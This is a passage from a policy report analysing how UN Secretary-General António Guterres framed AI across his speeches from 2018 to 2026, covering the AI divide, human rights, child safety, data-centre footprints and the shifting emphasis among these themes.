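China had its own reasons to support this language. Its resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits its complaint about American limits on chip exports. A year later Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China is one of those countries, but by speaking for the countries left out, it avoids the charge of concentration that Guterres directed at both powers.

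The United States objects to international control of AI. In the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". But in July 2025 Trump had ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. Buyers would get better access to AI, which might narrow the development gap, but they would depend more on American companies. China is also courting developing countries, with free models and training. Competition between the two could lower prices, but if each insisted on an exclusive relationship, efforts to close the AI divide would produce something like the Great Fracture.

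### Spreading AI and slowing it down

In the farewell address, Guterres asked for AI to be developed at a responsible pace and for developing countries to share in its benefits. These requests are broadly compatible, because pacing concerns the most powerful new systems, while a clinic that needs help reading scans can use existing ones. Developing the new systems more slowly might even help poorer countries by giving them time to train people and write laws before the next change.

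A slowdown could also entrench the companies that already lead. If governments agreed to one while American and Chinese companies were far ahead, those companies would keep their lead, and a newcomer might face rules that they never had to meet. Guterres's request that the leading countries share information and cooperate on testing is sensible, since they have the systems to test, but it gives them the most influence over what counts as safe. Developing countries that complained of being excluded from decisions about the AI race could also have very little say in how it is slowed. If AI can do as much for development as Guterres claimed, a slowdown would also delay some of those benefits.

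Concentration poses a harder problem for Guterres because it makes verification easier. Inspectors could more easily monitor a few companies with enormous data centres than hundreds of smaller developers, and any agreement on pacing would cover less as advanced chips and models spread. The Fund could not finance a competitor at the frontier with $3 billion for all developing countries together, so the conflict between wider access and verification is small for now. It would become serious if governments closed the sovereignty gap by giving many more countries the means to build frontier AI themselves.

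## Human rights and harms already under way

AI can harm even countries that don't build it. Their police can buy foreign face-recognition software, their voters can read AI-written lies, and their teenagers can confide in foreign chatbots designed for adults. Guterres has often described such harms in terms of human rights. Most of them don't require a frontier model, and he can cite them without making predictions.

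### Rights as a list, a standard and a limit

In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that AI could help people realise their rights, "particularly to health and education". He then said the High Commissioner for Human Rights was alarmed by evidence that AI can amplify bias, reinforce discrimination and "enable new levels of authoritarian surveillance". He did not describe the evidence before moving on to peace and security.

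Guterres also did not ask the Council for a moratorium, the strongest remedy the High Commissioner's office had proposed, although he repeated the office's alarm. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, had called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist.

Later in the speech he recommended that states write national AI strategies consistent with their obligations under humanitarian and human rights law. He also recommended that they agree on a global framework for overseeing data-driven technology in counter-terrorism, a field in which governments often justify surveillance. The first recommendation gives courts, journalists and opposition parties a standard for judging those strategies, though it creates no new duty, since states must already respect those obligations.

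By July 2026 Guterres was presenting rights as a limit on what people may hand over to machines. In Geneva he made "red lines" the second of his four priorities, said that human rights "are not negotiable", and added that AI must never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination". In justice, healthcare and policing, he said, "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer". This is the civilian counterpart of the human control he wants over weapons. He no longer mentioned surveillance, the item in the 2023 list most directly aimed at governments.

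The phrase "not negotiable" is stricter than human rights law, which bans torture without exception but allows governments to restrict privacy and free expression if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Most disputes about police use of AI are about whether a particular system meets those tests, and declaring a red line does not resolve them.

Guterres's rule that humans must decide is more specific, and European law has a version of it. Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. But Guterres applied his rule to "every high-stakes decision", which is too broad for medicine. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock automatically, and a patient who had to wait for a doctor's approval could die.

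The rule can also fail when people follow it. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that brought down the government in January 2021. They had used a model that scored applications for risk and counted foreign nationality against the applicant. Officials reviewed the files the model flagged, but did not know why it had flagged them. Humans made the decisions, as the rule requires, and the discrimination still occurred. Guterres's last two words, "and answer", are therefore the more useful part of the rule. An official who has to justify a decision to the person it affects needs reasons, which a risk score alone does not provide.

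### Lies that persuade

The June 2023 briefing at which Guterres relayed the developers' warnings was about disinformation. He was presenting a policy brief on digital platforms in general, and AI was only part of it. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he blamed a business model that puts engagement ahead of "privacy, truth, and the human rights of people".

His evidence was a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which he said had shown that false information "tends to multiply six times more" than true information on one platform. He seems to have meant a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. The sixfold difference they found was in speed, with true stories taking about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be shared. The study also found that automated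 accounts spread true and false news at about the same rate, so the difference came from human users. These findings fit his complaint about engagement but provide little evidence about AI.

As a remedy, Guterres proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Governments and companies would promise not to use or amplify disinformation and hate speech, and governments would guarantee independent media. Platforms would apply their rules equally in every language, give researchers access to data and make sure their AI applications complied with human rights. Advertisers would take responsibility for what their money supported. Guterres planned to issue the code himself, without a General Assembly vote, and in June 2024 he published the Global Principles for Information Integrity.

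A reporter from the Russian news agency RIA Novosti asked Guterres who would judge what was true. "I think all are needed for that," he replied, naming platforms, civil society, users, governments and advertisers. Sharing the job avoids having a single authority decide what is true, but it leaves open what happens when a government and a platform disagree.

His language about AI and lies then hardened. In July 2023 he said generative AI "could be a defining moment" for disinformation and hate speech. Three years later he said that a machine-enabled lie "can now persuade as effectively as the truth", and presented this as a warning from science. The claim is more modest than it sounds, because such a lie would have no advantage over the truth. The greater danger is probably that AI makes lies easy to produce in any quantity and language. He also said that people can now dismiss authentic evidence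 as fake. This could help a politician or an army caught on camera, even if nobody has faked anything.

He offered no remedy for this in Geneva. None of his four priorities dealt with lies, and the one he called "transparency" was about the environmental footprint of data centres.

### Three rules for children

Guterres was more concrete about children. He told the Geneva meeting that machines posing as friends had deceived children, that others had steered them towards self-harm, and that people were making abuse images of children "at the touch of a button". He gave no figures or cases. His main argument compared AI with toys and medicines. "We test every toy," he said, and nobody lets a medicine reach a child until it is proven safe. This overstates the testing of medicines, since doctors often prescribe children drugs that companies have tested only on adults. The comparison also supports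 legislation better than a pledge, because the law requires toy and drug makers to test their products.

The AI Child Safety Pledge covers "any system a child can reach", and its three rules deal with testing, sexual images and children in distress.

The rule on testing, "prove it is safe", would apply most widely, because a child can open almost any public chatbot. A company would have to test nearly everything it releases or keep children out, which usually means checking every user's age and collecting more personal data. Guterres also asked for independent oversight, but did not say who would provide it or what test result would count as proof of safety.

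The rule on sexual images is the clearest of the three and the hardest to argue with. Every company must keep its AI from generating sexual images of children, and must "detect, report and remove" them. But the pledge does nothing for adult women targeted by sexual deepfakes. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the same meeting that a reported 99 per cent of deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of people) are sexual and that 96 per cent target women and girls, according to Johnson.

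The rule on distress requires a system to stop the conversation and put the child in touch with "real human support". The software has to recognise distress from what the child types, and it will sometimes miss it or detect it where there is none. The rule also depends on someone being available to respond. In countries with no children's helpline, a system that stops as instructed could leave the child with nobody to talk to.

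When Guterres announced the pledge, he did not name any company that had joined. It was also unclear who should join. Johnson reported for the UN's news service that Guterres called on nations to adopt the pledge, though all three of its rules govern what companies do.

Large companies had already made similar promises. In April 2024 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that signed principles against AI-generated abuse images, drawn up by the child-protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human (The Star, *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI*, 2024). Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Stability AI joined too, according to 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something*, which objected that the collaboration so far amounted to a white paper from companies that were enabling the images. In November 2025 Google,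 Microsoft and OpenAI also signed a declaration at the Vatican, *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance, 2025). These precedents suggest that signatures will be easy to get. The UN pledge would add something if companies accepted independent oversight, which is the most burdensome part for them.

### The footprint of data centres

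On 23 June 2026, Guterres added an environmental complaint as the third of seven steps in *Secretary-General's special address at London Climate Action Week* (Guterres, 2026). The speech's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative asks every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. "It is time to come clean," he said.

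He supported this with two comparisons. By 2030, data centres could use more power than all but five countries, and enough water for the "basic needs" of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa for a year. Both come from Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a report by the UN's own university. Other estimates support the electricity figures but measure water very differently:

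| | UN University | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2025 | 448 terawatt-hours | 485 (International Energy Agency); 788 (S&P Global, including cryptocurrency mining) |
| Electricity, 2030 | 945 terawatt-hours | 945 (International Energy Agency, base case) |
| Water, 2025 | 4.5 trillion litres | 0.22 trillion (Rystad Energy, cooling only) |
| Water, 2030 | 9.3 trillion litres | 0.39 to 0.64 trillion (Rystad Energy, cooling only) |

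Published figures support the claim about electricity. *UN Scientists* (2026), from the UN information centre UNRIC, reports that if data centres were a country, they would have ranked eleventh in electricity use in 2025. Axios' *Sobering numbers on data centers' resource needs* (2026) puts them sixth in 2030. The matching figures for 2030 may not be independent forecasts, because the International Energy Agency had already published the same number in *Energy demand from AI*.

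But data centres also handle email, films and online banking. AI-focused centres used only about a third of all data centre electricity in 2025 and should use about half in 2030, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). An expert quoted in the Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* objected to placing "the whole burden" on AI. Comparing data centres' total use with that of whole countries also hides local differences. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity but more than 20 per cent of Ireland's and over a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. Those shares are better evidence for Guterres's complaint that host communities bear the burden.

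The water comparison is much weaker. The UN University counted the water footprint of the electricity the machines use, but most people who hear the comparison will picture water cooling the machines. Rystad Energy, a research firm, counted only direct cooling, and its estimate for 2030 is at most about a fourteenth of the UN University's, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The UN University's total for 2025, from an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, is about twenty times Rystad's.

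Guterres also strengthened the comparison in Geneva two weeks later by dropping the word "basic" and speaking of enough water "to meet the needs" of the same 1.3 billion people. Divided among them, 9.3 trillion litres is about 20 litres per person per day. That is roughly the minimum for drinking, cooking and washing hands, and a small fraction of what people in rich countries use at home.

Specialists disagree about whether to count the water used to generate data centres' electricity. Undark (2025) reported that Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, thinks it should be left out because nobody counts it for other industries. In *Is the AI water panic real?*, Thomas Scrimgeour (2026) of the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, argued that counting both a data centre's hydroelectric power and the water that generates it is double counting, since the water would flow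 past the dam anyway. He also argued that spare water in a Swedish reservoir cannot help a household in sub-Saharan Africa. He is right about Sweden, so comparing the two places gives a misleading picture of who loses water to whom. He is only partly right about dams, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation and many coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it for cooling. He also gave the UN total as 3.7 trillion litres, which is well under half the real figure.

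Guterres asked for renewable energy without saying which kinds, but the research behind his request found serious drawbacks to bioenergy. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70 per cent on average, but multiplies its water footprint more than thirtyfold and its land footprint a hundredfold, according to UNRIC. Miriam Aczel, the report's lead author, warned that anyone who judges AI by carbon alone might wrongly think renewables make it clean. Guterres's deadline is also demanding, since renewables supplied about 27 per cent of data centres' electricity and coal about 30 per cent, according to IEA figures reported in *‘It is time to come clean’* (St. John, 2026). A strict reading of his request would exclude nuclear power, which Amazon and Google plan to use and which Guterres himself praised in Geneva as a trusted technology.

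His demand for disclosure is easier to defend. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports that no law requires companies to publish many of these figures and that no common standard exists. Of the four largest operators, only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, calculated that this was about 24 times the amount used at Meta's own sites. Rystad puts the ratio for American data centres at more than two to one, so companies would need to agree on a method before anyone could compare their reports. Undark reported that a city in Oregon fought a newspaper for months in 2022 to keep a Google data centre's water use secret. Google began publishing its figures after the lawsuit.

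However, companywide figures would be of little use to these communities because they average out differences between sites. Amazon's cloud division reported using 0.02 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm and 2.85 in Jakarta. Microsoft has started to publish figures for individual sites, which would be a better model for the initiative.

In Geneva, Guterres said that "a few companies have taken first steps" but did not name them. Before the launch, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, had told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint and that she wanted a single standard. Yet de Vries-Gao ranked Amazon last of the four for transparency, partly because it does not publish its electricity use. An earlier French-led effort, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, had trouble attracting the most important companies. It began in February 2025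 with more than 90 members, 37 of them companies, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Nvidia was a member, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not, according to Sustainable Tech Partner (2025).

### Why these themes suit the office

Guterres can ask governments to keep human rights promises they have already made, which is easier than asking for a new treaty. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. UNEP notes that more than 190 countries have adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI, which also cover the environment. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a US-drafted resolution that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

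The harms are also visible to ordinary people, for example in abuse images and town water bills, whereas the case for catastrophic risk rests partly on laboratory tests and projections. A government that thinks extinction from AI is absurd can still act on these harms. President Trump, who called the fear of extinction a hoax, signed a law in May 2025 that requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

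The human rights framework does not fit AI perfectly. The recommendations on ethics are not binding, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Human rights treaties also bind states, not the companies that build most of the systems Guterres criticized. This is partly why his newest proposals are pledges.

### Unnamed states, unenforced pledges and censorship

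Guterres seldom names the governments that use AI to violate rights. He spoke of "authoritarian surveillance" in 2023 without naming a state. At the June 2023 briefing he condemned internet shutdowns that "lack any legal basis", again without an example, so a government that carries out mass surveillance could endorse both speeches.

Other parts of the UN can be more specific. In August 2022 the High Commissioner's office published a report on serious rights violations in China's Xinjiang region, including intrusive surveillance. The Secretary-General needs Beijing's cooperation on nearly everything, so he has reason to leave such findings to that office. But he could have cited the report to the Security Council without making any accusation of his own, and he used a general phrase instead.

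Pledges without enforcement invite the complaint that companies get good publicity for promises they can break. Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on the environmental effects of AI, told Axios that he did not expect regulation soon and that pressure from business customers would have to substitute for it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that deceives consumers, and breaking a public safety pledge could count as deception. This works only if the pledge is precise enough to check. A regulator could check whether a company had kept a pledge to "detect, report and remove", but "prove it is safe" would first need a defined test.

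The United States objects that rules about false information lead to censorship. In an order signed on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump accused the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The following month Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that American AI must not become a tool for authoritarian censorship, and criticised European rules on policing "so-called misinformation". The objection has little force against the pledge on abuse images or the disclosure of water use, but it is a serious objection to the 2023 code.

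Guterres partly addressed this problem by making his proposals voluntary, including protections for independent media, and condemning governments that shut down the internet. But he also proposed "agreed protocols for a rapid response" by governments and platforms during conflict and "high social tensions". Lies can get people killed at such times, but that is also when governments have the most to gain from calling their critics liars. He named no independent body to distinguish lies from criticism.

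## How the balance among the themes shifted

Guterres's statements about AI in different years can be compared fairly only if the occasions were similar. The Security Council deals with peace and security, so autonomous weapons are likely to come up there whether or not he has become more worried about them. Two series of speeches allow such a comparison: his address opening the General Assembly's debate each September, and his speeches to four Council meetings on AI and technology, in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and November 2026.

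### The coding method

For each speech, this report coded which of the five themes Guterres tied to AI, the order in which he raised them, whom he credited with the warning and what he asked for. Another reader could reasonably code some passages differently.

A theme counts only if the Secretary-General tied it to AI rather than to technology in general. This matters most for 2018, when he complained that people were using "the digital revolution" to discriminate against women. Counting that complaint under human rights would make his early speeches look more like the later ones. AI-made lies and harm to children count under human rights. The nuclear theme covers both his nuclear comparisons and his warnings about AI in nuclear command. Jobs and great-power rivalry fall outside the five themes, but the table includes them because he kept returning to them.

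The coding uses full official texts for the Assembly addresses of 2018, 2019 and 2025 and for the Council speech of July 2023. For the other four speeches, it uses press reports and UN summaries, which select and rearrange his remarks and may leave out themes he raised. The table does not cover the Assembly addresses of 2020 to 2024, so it cannot show in which of those years a change began.

### A worked example: Geneva, 6 July 2026

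The speech that opened the Global Dialogue belongs to neither series, but it is a good test of the method because it covers all five themes.

Guterres opened by saying that AI was spreading faster than anyone could keep up with, "including the people building it". He did not cite these developers as witnesses. He added that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", without saying who was running it, and credited the warnings to "the science", meaning the Scientific Panel.

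His warning about speed mentioned lines that "cannot be uncrossed". This only just counts as catastrophic risk, because he didn't say what would happen if they were crossed. His warning about power counts under the AI divide, and his warning about truth counts under human rights. He then criticised "vibe-coding", slang for letting AI write software without looking closely at the result, and said that "we cannot vibe-code the future of humanity". This put some of the blame on ordinary users who trust AI and hope for the best, whereas elsewhere in the speech he addressed governments and companies.

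After a passage on benefits, the Secretary-General said the choice was between "governing by design" and "drifting by default". This leaves out the option of stopping or slowing down.

The Secretary-General then made his requests under the headings of safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. After the list he raised autonomous weapons, which he introduced as an exception because the Dialogue was about civilian AI. He mentioned nuclear energy last, as an example of a trusted technology. The coded order is therefore catastrophic risk, divide, rights, autonomous weapons and nuclear.

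That order poorly reflects what he emphasized. He used his harshest words for the weapons, which came fourth, and spent the most time on children, although none of his three warnings mentioned them. The coding shows only what a speech contains and how he arranged it, not how much he cared about each part.

### Eight speeches side by side

| Speech | Basis | Themes tied to AI, in order | Source of the warning | Main requests |
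|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, September 2018 | Full text | Autonomous weapons (also jobs, from technology in general) | None named | Cooperation through the UN; more work to build trust |
| Assembly, September 2019 | Full text | None of the five (rivalry only) | None named | A "universal system" with strong institutions |
| Council, July 2023 | Full text | Rights, catastrophic risk, nuclear, autonomous weapons, divide | AI's creators; the High Commissioner for Human Rights | A UN body on AI; a weapons treaty by 2026 |
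| Council, December 2024 | Press reports | Autonomous weapons and nuclear, order unclear | Unclear | International guardrails |
| Assembly, September 2025 | Full text | Rights, divide, autonomous weapons, catastrophic risk | None named | Common standards; voluntary financing |
| Council, September 2025 | UN summary | Autonomous weapons, nuclear, rights, divide | Unclear | A weapons treaty by 2026; human control of nuclear weapons |
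| Assembly, September 2026 | Press reports | All five, order unclear | AI's developers | Responsible pacing; a risk framework; shared safety information |
| Council, November 2026 | Press reports | Nuclear, autonomous weapons, rights, divide (also rivalry) | Unclear | Baselines for frontier AI; a risk framework; weapons negotiations |

In his 2018 address, Guterres named two especially urgent challenges, climate change and the risks of new technology. He used the words "artificial intelligence" only three times, because most of the technology passage was about crime, social media and work. In 2019 he used them once. In September 2025 he named AI six times, although technology was only the fourth of the five choices he set before leaders. By then, the part of the address that had once covered technology as a whole was about AI.

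### Testing a simple chronology

On one reading, the Secretary-General's speeches fall into four periods. Before 2023, he talked about weapons, jobs and rivalry. In mid-2023, he turned to catastrophe and the developers' warnings. In 2024 and 2025, he concentrated on the AI divide, human rights and new institutions. In September 2026, he returned to the developers' warnings alongside all the earlier themes.

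In 2018 the Secretary-General warned that people would need retraining "at previously unimaginable scales" and that governments might eventually have to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. His 2019 address warned of a Great Fracture and included one line about machines taking people's jobs. In January 2020 he told the General Assembly that four horsemen threatened the world's future, one of them the dark side of the digital world. CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the ‘dark side of the digital world’* reports that he spoke of automation, autonomous weapons and digital fragmentation.

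But he did not drop these subjects afterwards. In September 2023 he again warned the Assembly of a great fracture, this time with "diverging strategies on technology and artificial intelligence". In New Delhi in February 2026 he was still talking about jobs, and called for investment in workers so that AI "augments human potential — not replaces it", as New India Abroad reported. The absence of a subject from one speech also does not prove much. The 2019 speech did not mention autonomous weapons, although six months earlier he had told the expert group in Geneva that states should prohibit them.

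The description of mid-2023 is the least accurate. In his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, Guterres covered all five themes, and human rights came first. His sentence about the warnings of AI's developers takes up fifteen words of a speech of more than a thousand. He spent far more of the speech on intentional misuse, existing UN guidelines and the tasks of a possible new agency. The impression that the developers' warnings dominated that summer comes mainly from his June press briefing and the headlines about it.

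The word "existential" is also rarer than its fame suggests. In the four full texts in the table and the Geneva speech, he used it about AI only once, in 2023, when he cited the technology's creators. In 2018 he spoke of "existential threats to people and planet" in general. He called AI an existential danger more freely at Davos and at his September 2026 press conference. Listeners there might remember one striking phrase, and no government had to vote on it.

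Guterres's Assembly address of 23 September 2025, *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, fits the third period well. He said that technology must promote human rights and that power over AI was "concentrated in a few hands". He welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly had established the month before. He said that all countries must be able to "design and develop AI – not just consume it", and that none should be "locked out of the digital future" or locked into systems it could not shape. But he also listed tools for "mass surveillance, mass social control, mass disruption, and even mass destruction". The last is a catastrophic risk, which he now asserted himself in a single phrase, without citing developers or giving evidence.

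The last part of the chronology correctly states that Guterres brought the developers back in September 2026, but it wrongly treats frontier safety as part of their return. He had already asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" in Geneva that July. He repeated both requests in the Council in November, according to Xinhua. The developers' calls for a slowdown came two months after the Geneva speech, so they cannot have prompted these requests, although they probably encouraged him to add pacing.

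The Secretary-General added new themes more often than he replaced old ones. He seldom dropped a theme for long, and the changes were mostly in which theme he raised first and whose authority he cited.

His most constant complaint, that technology is moving faster than people can govern it, falls outside the five themes. In 2018 he said that technology was "outracing institutions". In July 2023 he told the Council that innovation would never move so slowly again. In December 2024, according to the United Nations' summary of his speech, he said that AI was outpacing people's ability to govern it, and in September 2025 he said that it was outpacing "regulation and responsibility". Only the 2019 address lacks the complaint. In the earlier speeches he responded by asking institutions to catch up. In September 2026 he also asked, for the first time in these speeches, for conditions under which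 the technology itself could move at a responsible pace.

### Two speeches in two days

In September 2025, Guterres spoke about AI to the General Assembly and, the next day, to the Security Council. The technology and his opinions are unlikely to have changed in a day, so most of the differences between the two speeches must come from the occasion.

On the first day he named autonomous weapons as one of AI's "new frontiers" of risk and said that no machine should decide who lives or dies. He did not ask for a ban or a treaty, or mention AI in nuclear command. On the second day, the military use of AI was the first of his four priorities, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General warns humanity cannot rely on algorithms*. He repeated his demands for a weapons treaty by 2026 and human control over nuclear decisions. He still called for closing the capacity gap, but listed it last.

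Guterres's two September speeches, given within a day of each other to the Assembly and the Council, differed as much in their emphasis on weapons as his Assembly address of 2025 and his Council speech of November 2026. The change of venue could therefore explain the difference over those fourteen months, which does not by itself show that he had grown more worried about weapons.

The Council's members also choose the topics of its meetings. Latvia held the presidency in November 2026 and chose the theme of conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) reported that members would discuss early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and recovery after conflicts. Guterres discussed using AI for peacekeeping logistics, mediation and the evacuation of wounded people, according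 to Yeni Şafak. These remarks reflect Latvia's choice of theme at least as much as any new interest of his own.

### Geneva and Shanghai, eleven days apart

In July 2026 Guterres gave two speeches that were entirely about AI. He gave the first in Geneva, where he was opening a UN meeting for all member states, and the second at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he was a guest of President Xi Jinping. The text of the Shanghai speech is an automatic UN transcript, so single words may be wrong, but *Guterres*, an account on Global Issues, contains the same three priorities and many of the same quotations.

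These are approximate word counts for the parts of each speech:

| | Geneva, 6 July | Shanghai, 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priorities | Safety, red lines, capacity, transparency; weapons afterwards | Capacity, safety, sustainability |
| Words under "safety" | 280, of which 215 on children | 65, of which 17 on children |
| Words under "capacity" | 155 | 125 |
| Words on the environmental footprint | 140 | 90 |
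| Words on human rights as such | 35 | 5 |
| Words on autonomous weapons | 100 | None |

Guterres gave safety nearly twice as many words as capacity in Geneva, but only half as many in Shanghai. He repeated most of his practical requests in Shanghai, including common approaches to testing, support for the Global Fund and the Network, disclosure of AI's environmental footprint, and proof that a system is safe before a child can use it (*Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*). He did not mention the danger of AI-generated lies or the AI Child Safety Pledge, which he had launched less than two weeks earlier.

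He did not mention killer robots or a ban either. He came closest when he said that humans must keep control over "every life-and-death decision", which could equally refer to decisions in hospitals. He may have thought the subject out of place at a conference about industry and development, although he had raised the weapons in Geneva at a meeting about civilian AI. Fear of offending his hosts is not an obvious explanation, because China was not among the five countries that voted against treaty negotiations that October. Hürriyet Daily News listed those as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

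The change in how he spoke about human rights is easier to connect with the host. In Geneva he had called them "not negotiable" and applied them to justice, healthcare and policing. In Shanghai he said only that "Human rights must be protected", which gives a government that uses AI to watch its citizens much less to object to.

The transcript has seven references to China by name, all favourable. Guterres called Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative a very strong message of "commitment and leadership". He described a newer body as its "natural development". The body's name is garbled in the transcript, but it is probably the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. He also credited China with advancing the first Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building and with requiring data centres to use more renewable power each year.

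His praise for China's open-source strategy, which he called "an enormous global success", matters most to his argument. He said developing countries needed "open models countries can adapt", a request he had not made in Geneva. Open models help countries that cannot afford to build their own, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make later users keep its safeguards. In 2023 he had counted the wide availability of powerful models among the obstacles to governing AI. In Shanghai he asked for open models and common safety standards in the same speech without explaining how the standards would apply to those models.

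His Shanghai speech was milder only in part. He began by saying that AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks, a stronger statement than anything he said about catastrophe in Geneva. He also said in China, one of the two leading AI powers, that "a handful of countries" must not govern the technology. But the danger he went on to describe was inequality between North and South, which China presents itself as helping to solve.

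The Shanghai speech was shorter, at about 850 words, so he had to leave something out. The host, audience and purpose of the event also differed, and two speeches are too few to separate the effects of these differences. But the speeches do show that much of the apparent shift among his themes can happen within two weeks, so a single speech is weak evidence of what he thought in a given year.

### What could explain the changes over time

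The occasion does not fully explain the shift, because the General Assembly address also changed, and it has the same audience every September. New technology is enough to explain the jump in attention around July 2023, when Guterres told the Security Council that generative AI had left him "shocked and impressed" and that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. But it does not explain why AI shrank from a subject of the Assembly address in 2018 to an item in a list in 2019, because the technology also improved during that year.

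New warnings only partly explain the shift, because Guterres did not always use the ones available to him. According to the UN's summary of the September 2025 Council meeting, Yoshua Bengio said that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. The summary does not show Guterres raising such fears, though it may be incomplete, and he did not raise them in his Assembly address the day before. A year later he gave the developers a prominent place, days after the heads of several leading companies had backed a slowdown. He seems to have responded less to the content of the warnings, which had changed little, than to who was making them and how recently.

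The mandates he won from member states explain the changes in his requests better than they explain the changes in his warnings. In 2018 he could offer the UN only as a "platform" for drawing attention to the issue. In 2023 he welcomed the idea of a new UN body, and one of the models he named, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, resembles the Scientific Panel that the Assembly later created. After that he stopped asking for a new body in the Assembly address and asked governments to use the two they had, the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. In Geneva he said that the Advisory Body had made the call, the Pact and the Compact had given the mandate, the Scientific Panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue had to give direction. This account makes the process sound more orderly than it was, because it leaves out the proposal for an agency with powers like those of the International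 Atomic Energy Agency, which governments had not adopted.

A change of speechwriters could also shift the emphasis. The drafters' names do not appear in the speeches, but so much material is reused that the speeches seem to come from an office that keeps its old texts. In December 2024 the Secretary-General praised AI for identifying food insecurity, predicting displacement, and finding and clearing landmines, and in November 2026 he gave nearly the same list. In 2023 he compared the two months ChatGPT took to spread with the fifty years printed books took to spread across Europe, and in 2026 he compared the two years AI took to reach a billion people with the fifteen the internet took.

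In Geneva, the Secretary-General said that "a society that cannot agree on what is real cannot defend itself". Four months later, according to Xinhua, he told the Security Council that parties who cannot agree on what is real "cannot agree on peace". The later line keeps half of the earlier sentence and changes the rest to suit a body that deals with conflict. A new drafter who adapted earlier lines this way would probably change the examples and phrasing more than the balance among the themes.

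Guterres may also have felt freer as his term ended, since he no longer needed any government's support for reappointment. In September 2025 the American representative told the Council that fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" were "dangers to progress". A year later, when the American president was even more dismissive of the idea, Guterres called runaway AI an existential threat, which fits this explanation. But if he did feel freer, he used the freedom selectively. In his Shanghai speech only two months earlier, he was as considerate of a powerful government as at any time in the decade, and he reduced human rights to one short sentence.

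## What the speeches changed on the international agenda

When Guterres raised AI in the General Assembly in 2017, hardly anyone else did. In 2026 about two-thirds of member states mentioned it there, and the UN had a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI. He had called for international cooperation on AI throughout those nine years. But companies also released far more capable systems over the same period, and several governments had their own reasons to take up the issue.

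### Three tests of influence

To separate the Secretary-General's influence from other causes, it helps to ask whether he spoke before others acted, whether states adopted his wording or his proposals, and whether the change would probably have happened without him.

Timing is the easiest evidence of the Secretary-General's influence to check, but also the weakest. He always speaks before the leaders in the General Assembly because he presents his annual report first, so their raising AI after him does not by itself show that he influenced them. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79*, for example, summarises his remarks on AI in the 2024 debate and then reports that "Other countries followed suit".

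A proposal's adoption is better evidence of the speeches' influence, although states can keep its name and drop most of its content. The most important question is what would have happened without the Secretary-General, which is a matter of judgement.

Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneurs" for people who persuade governments to accept a new standard of behaviour. Ian Johnstone applied the idea to the UN in *The Secretary-General as Norm Entrepreneur* (2007). In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that a new standard rarely spreads quickly before about a third of states accept it, and that some states matter more than others because the standard cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States and China are indispensable to rules on frontier AI, so support from many other states may matter less than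 it appears to.

### How many leaders mentioned AI

Guterres says that only two other leaders mentioned AI at the Assembly in 2017. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* quotes his 2023 version, in which they were the only two who "even uttered the term". Taken literally, that count would leave out a leader who talked about robots or automation without using the term.

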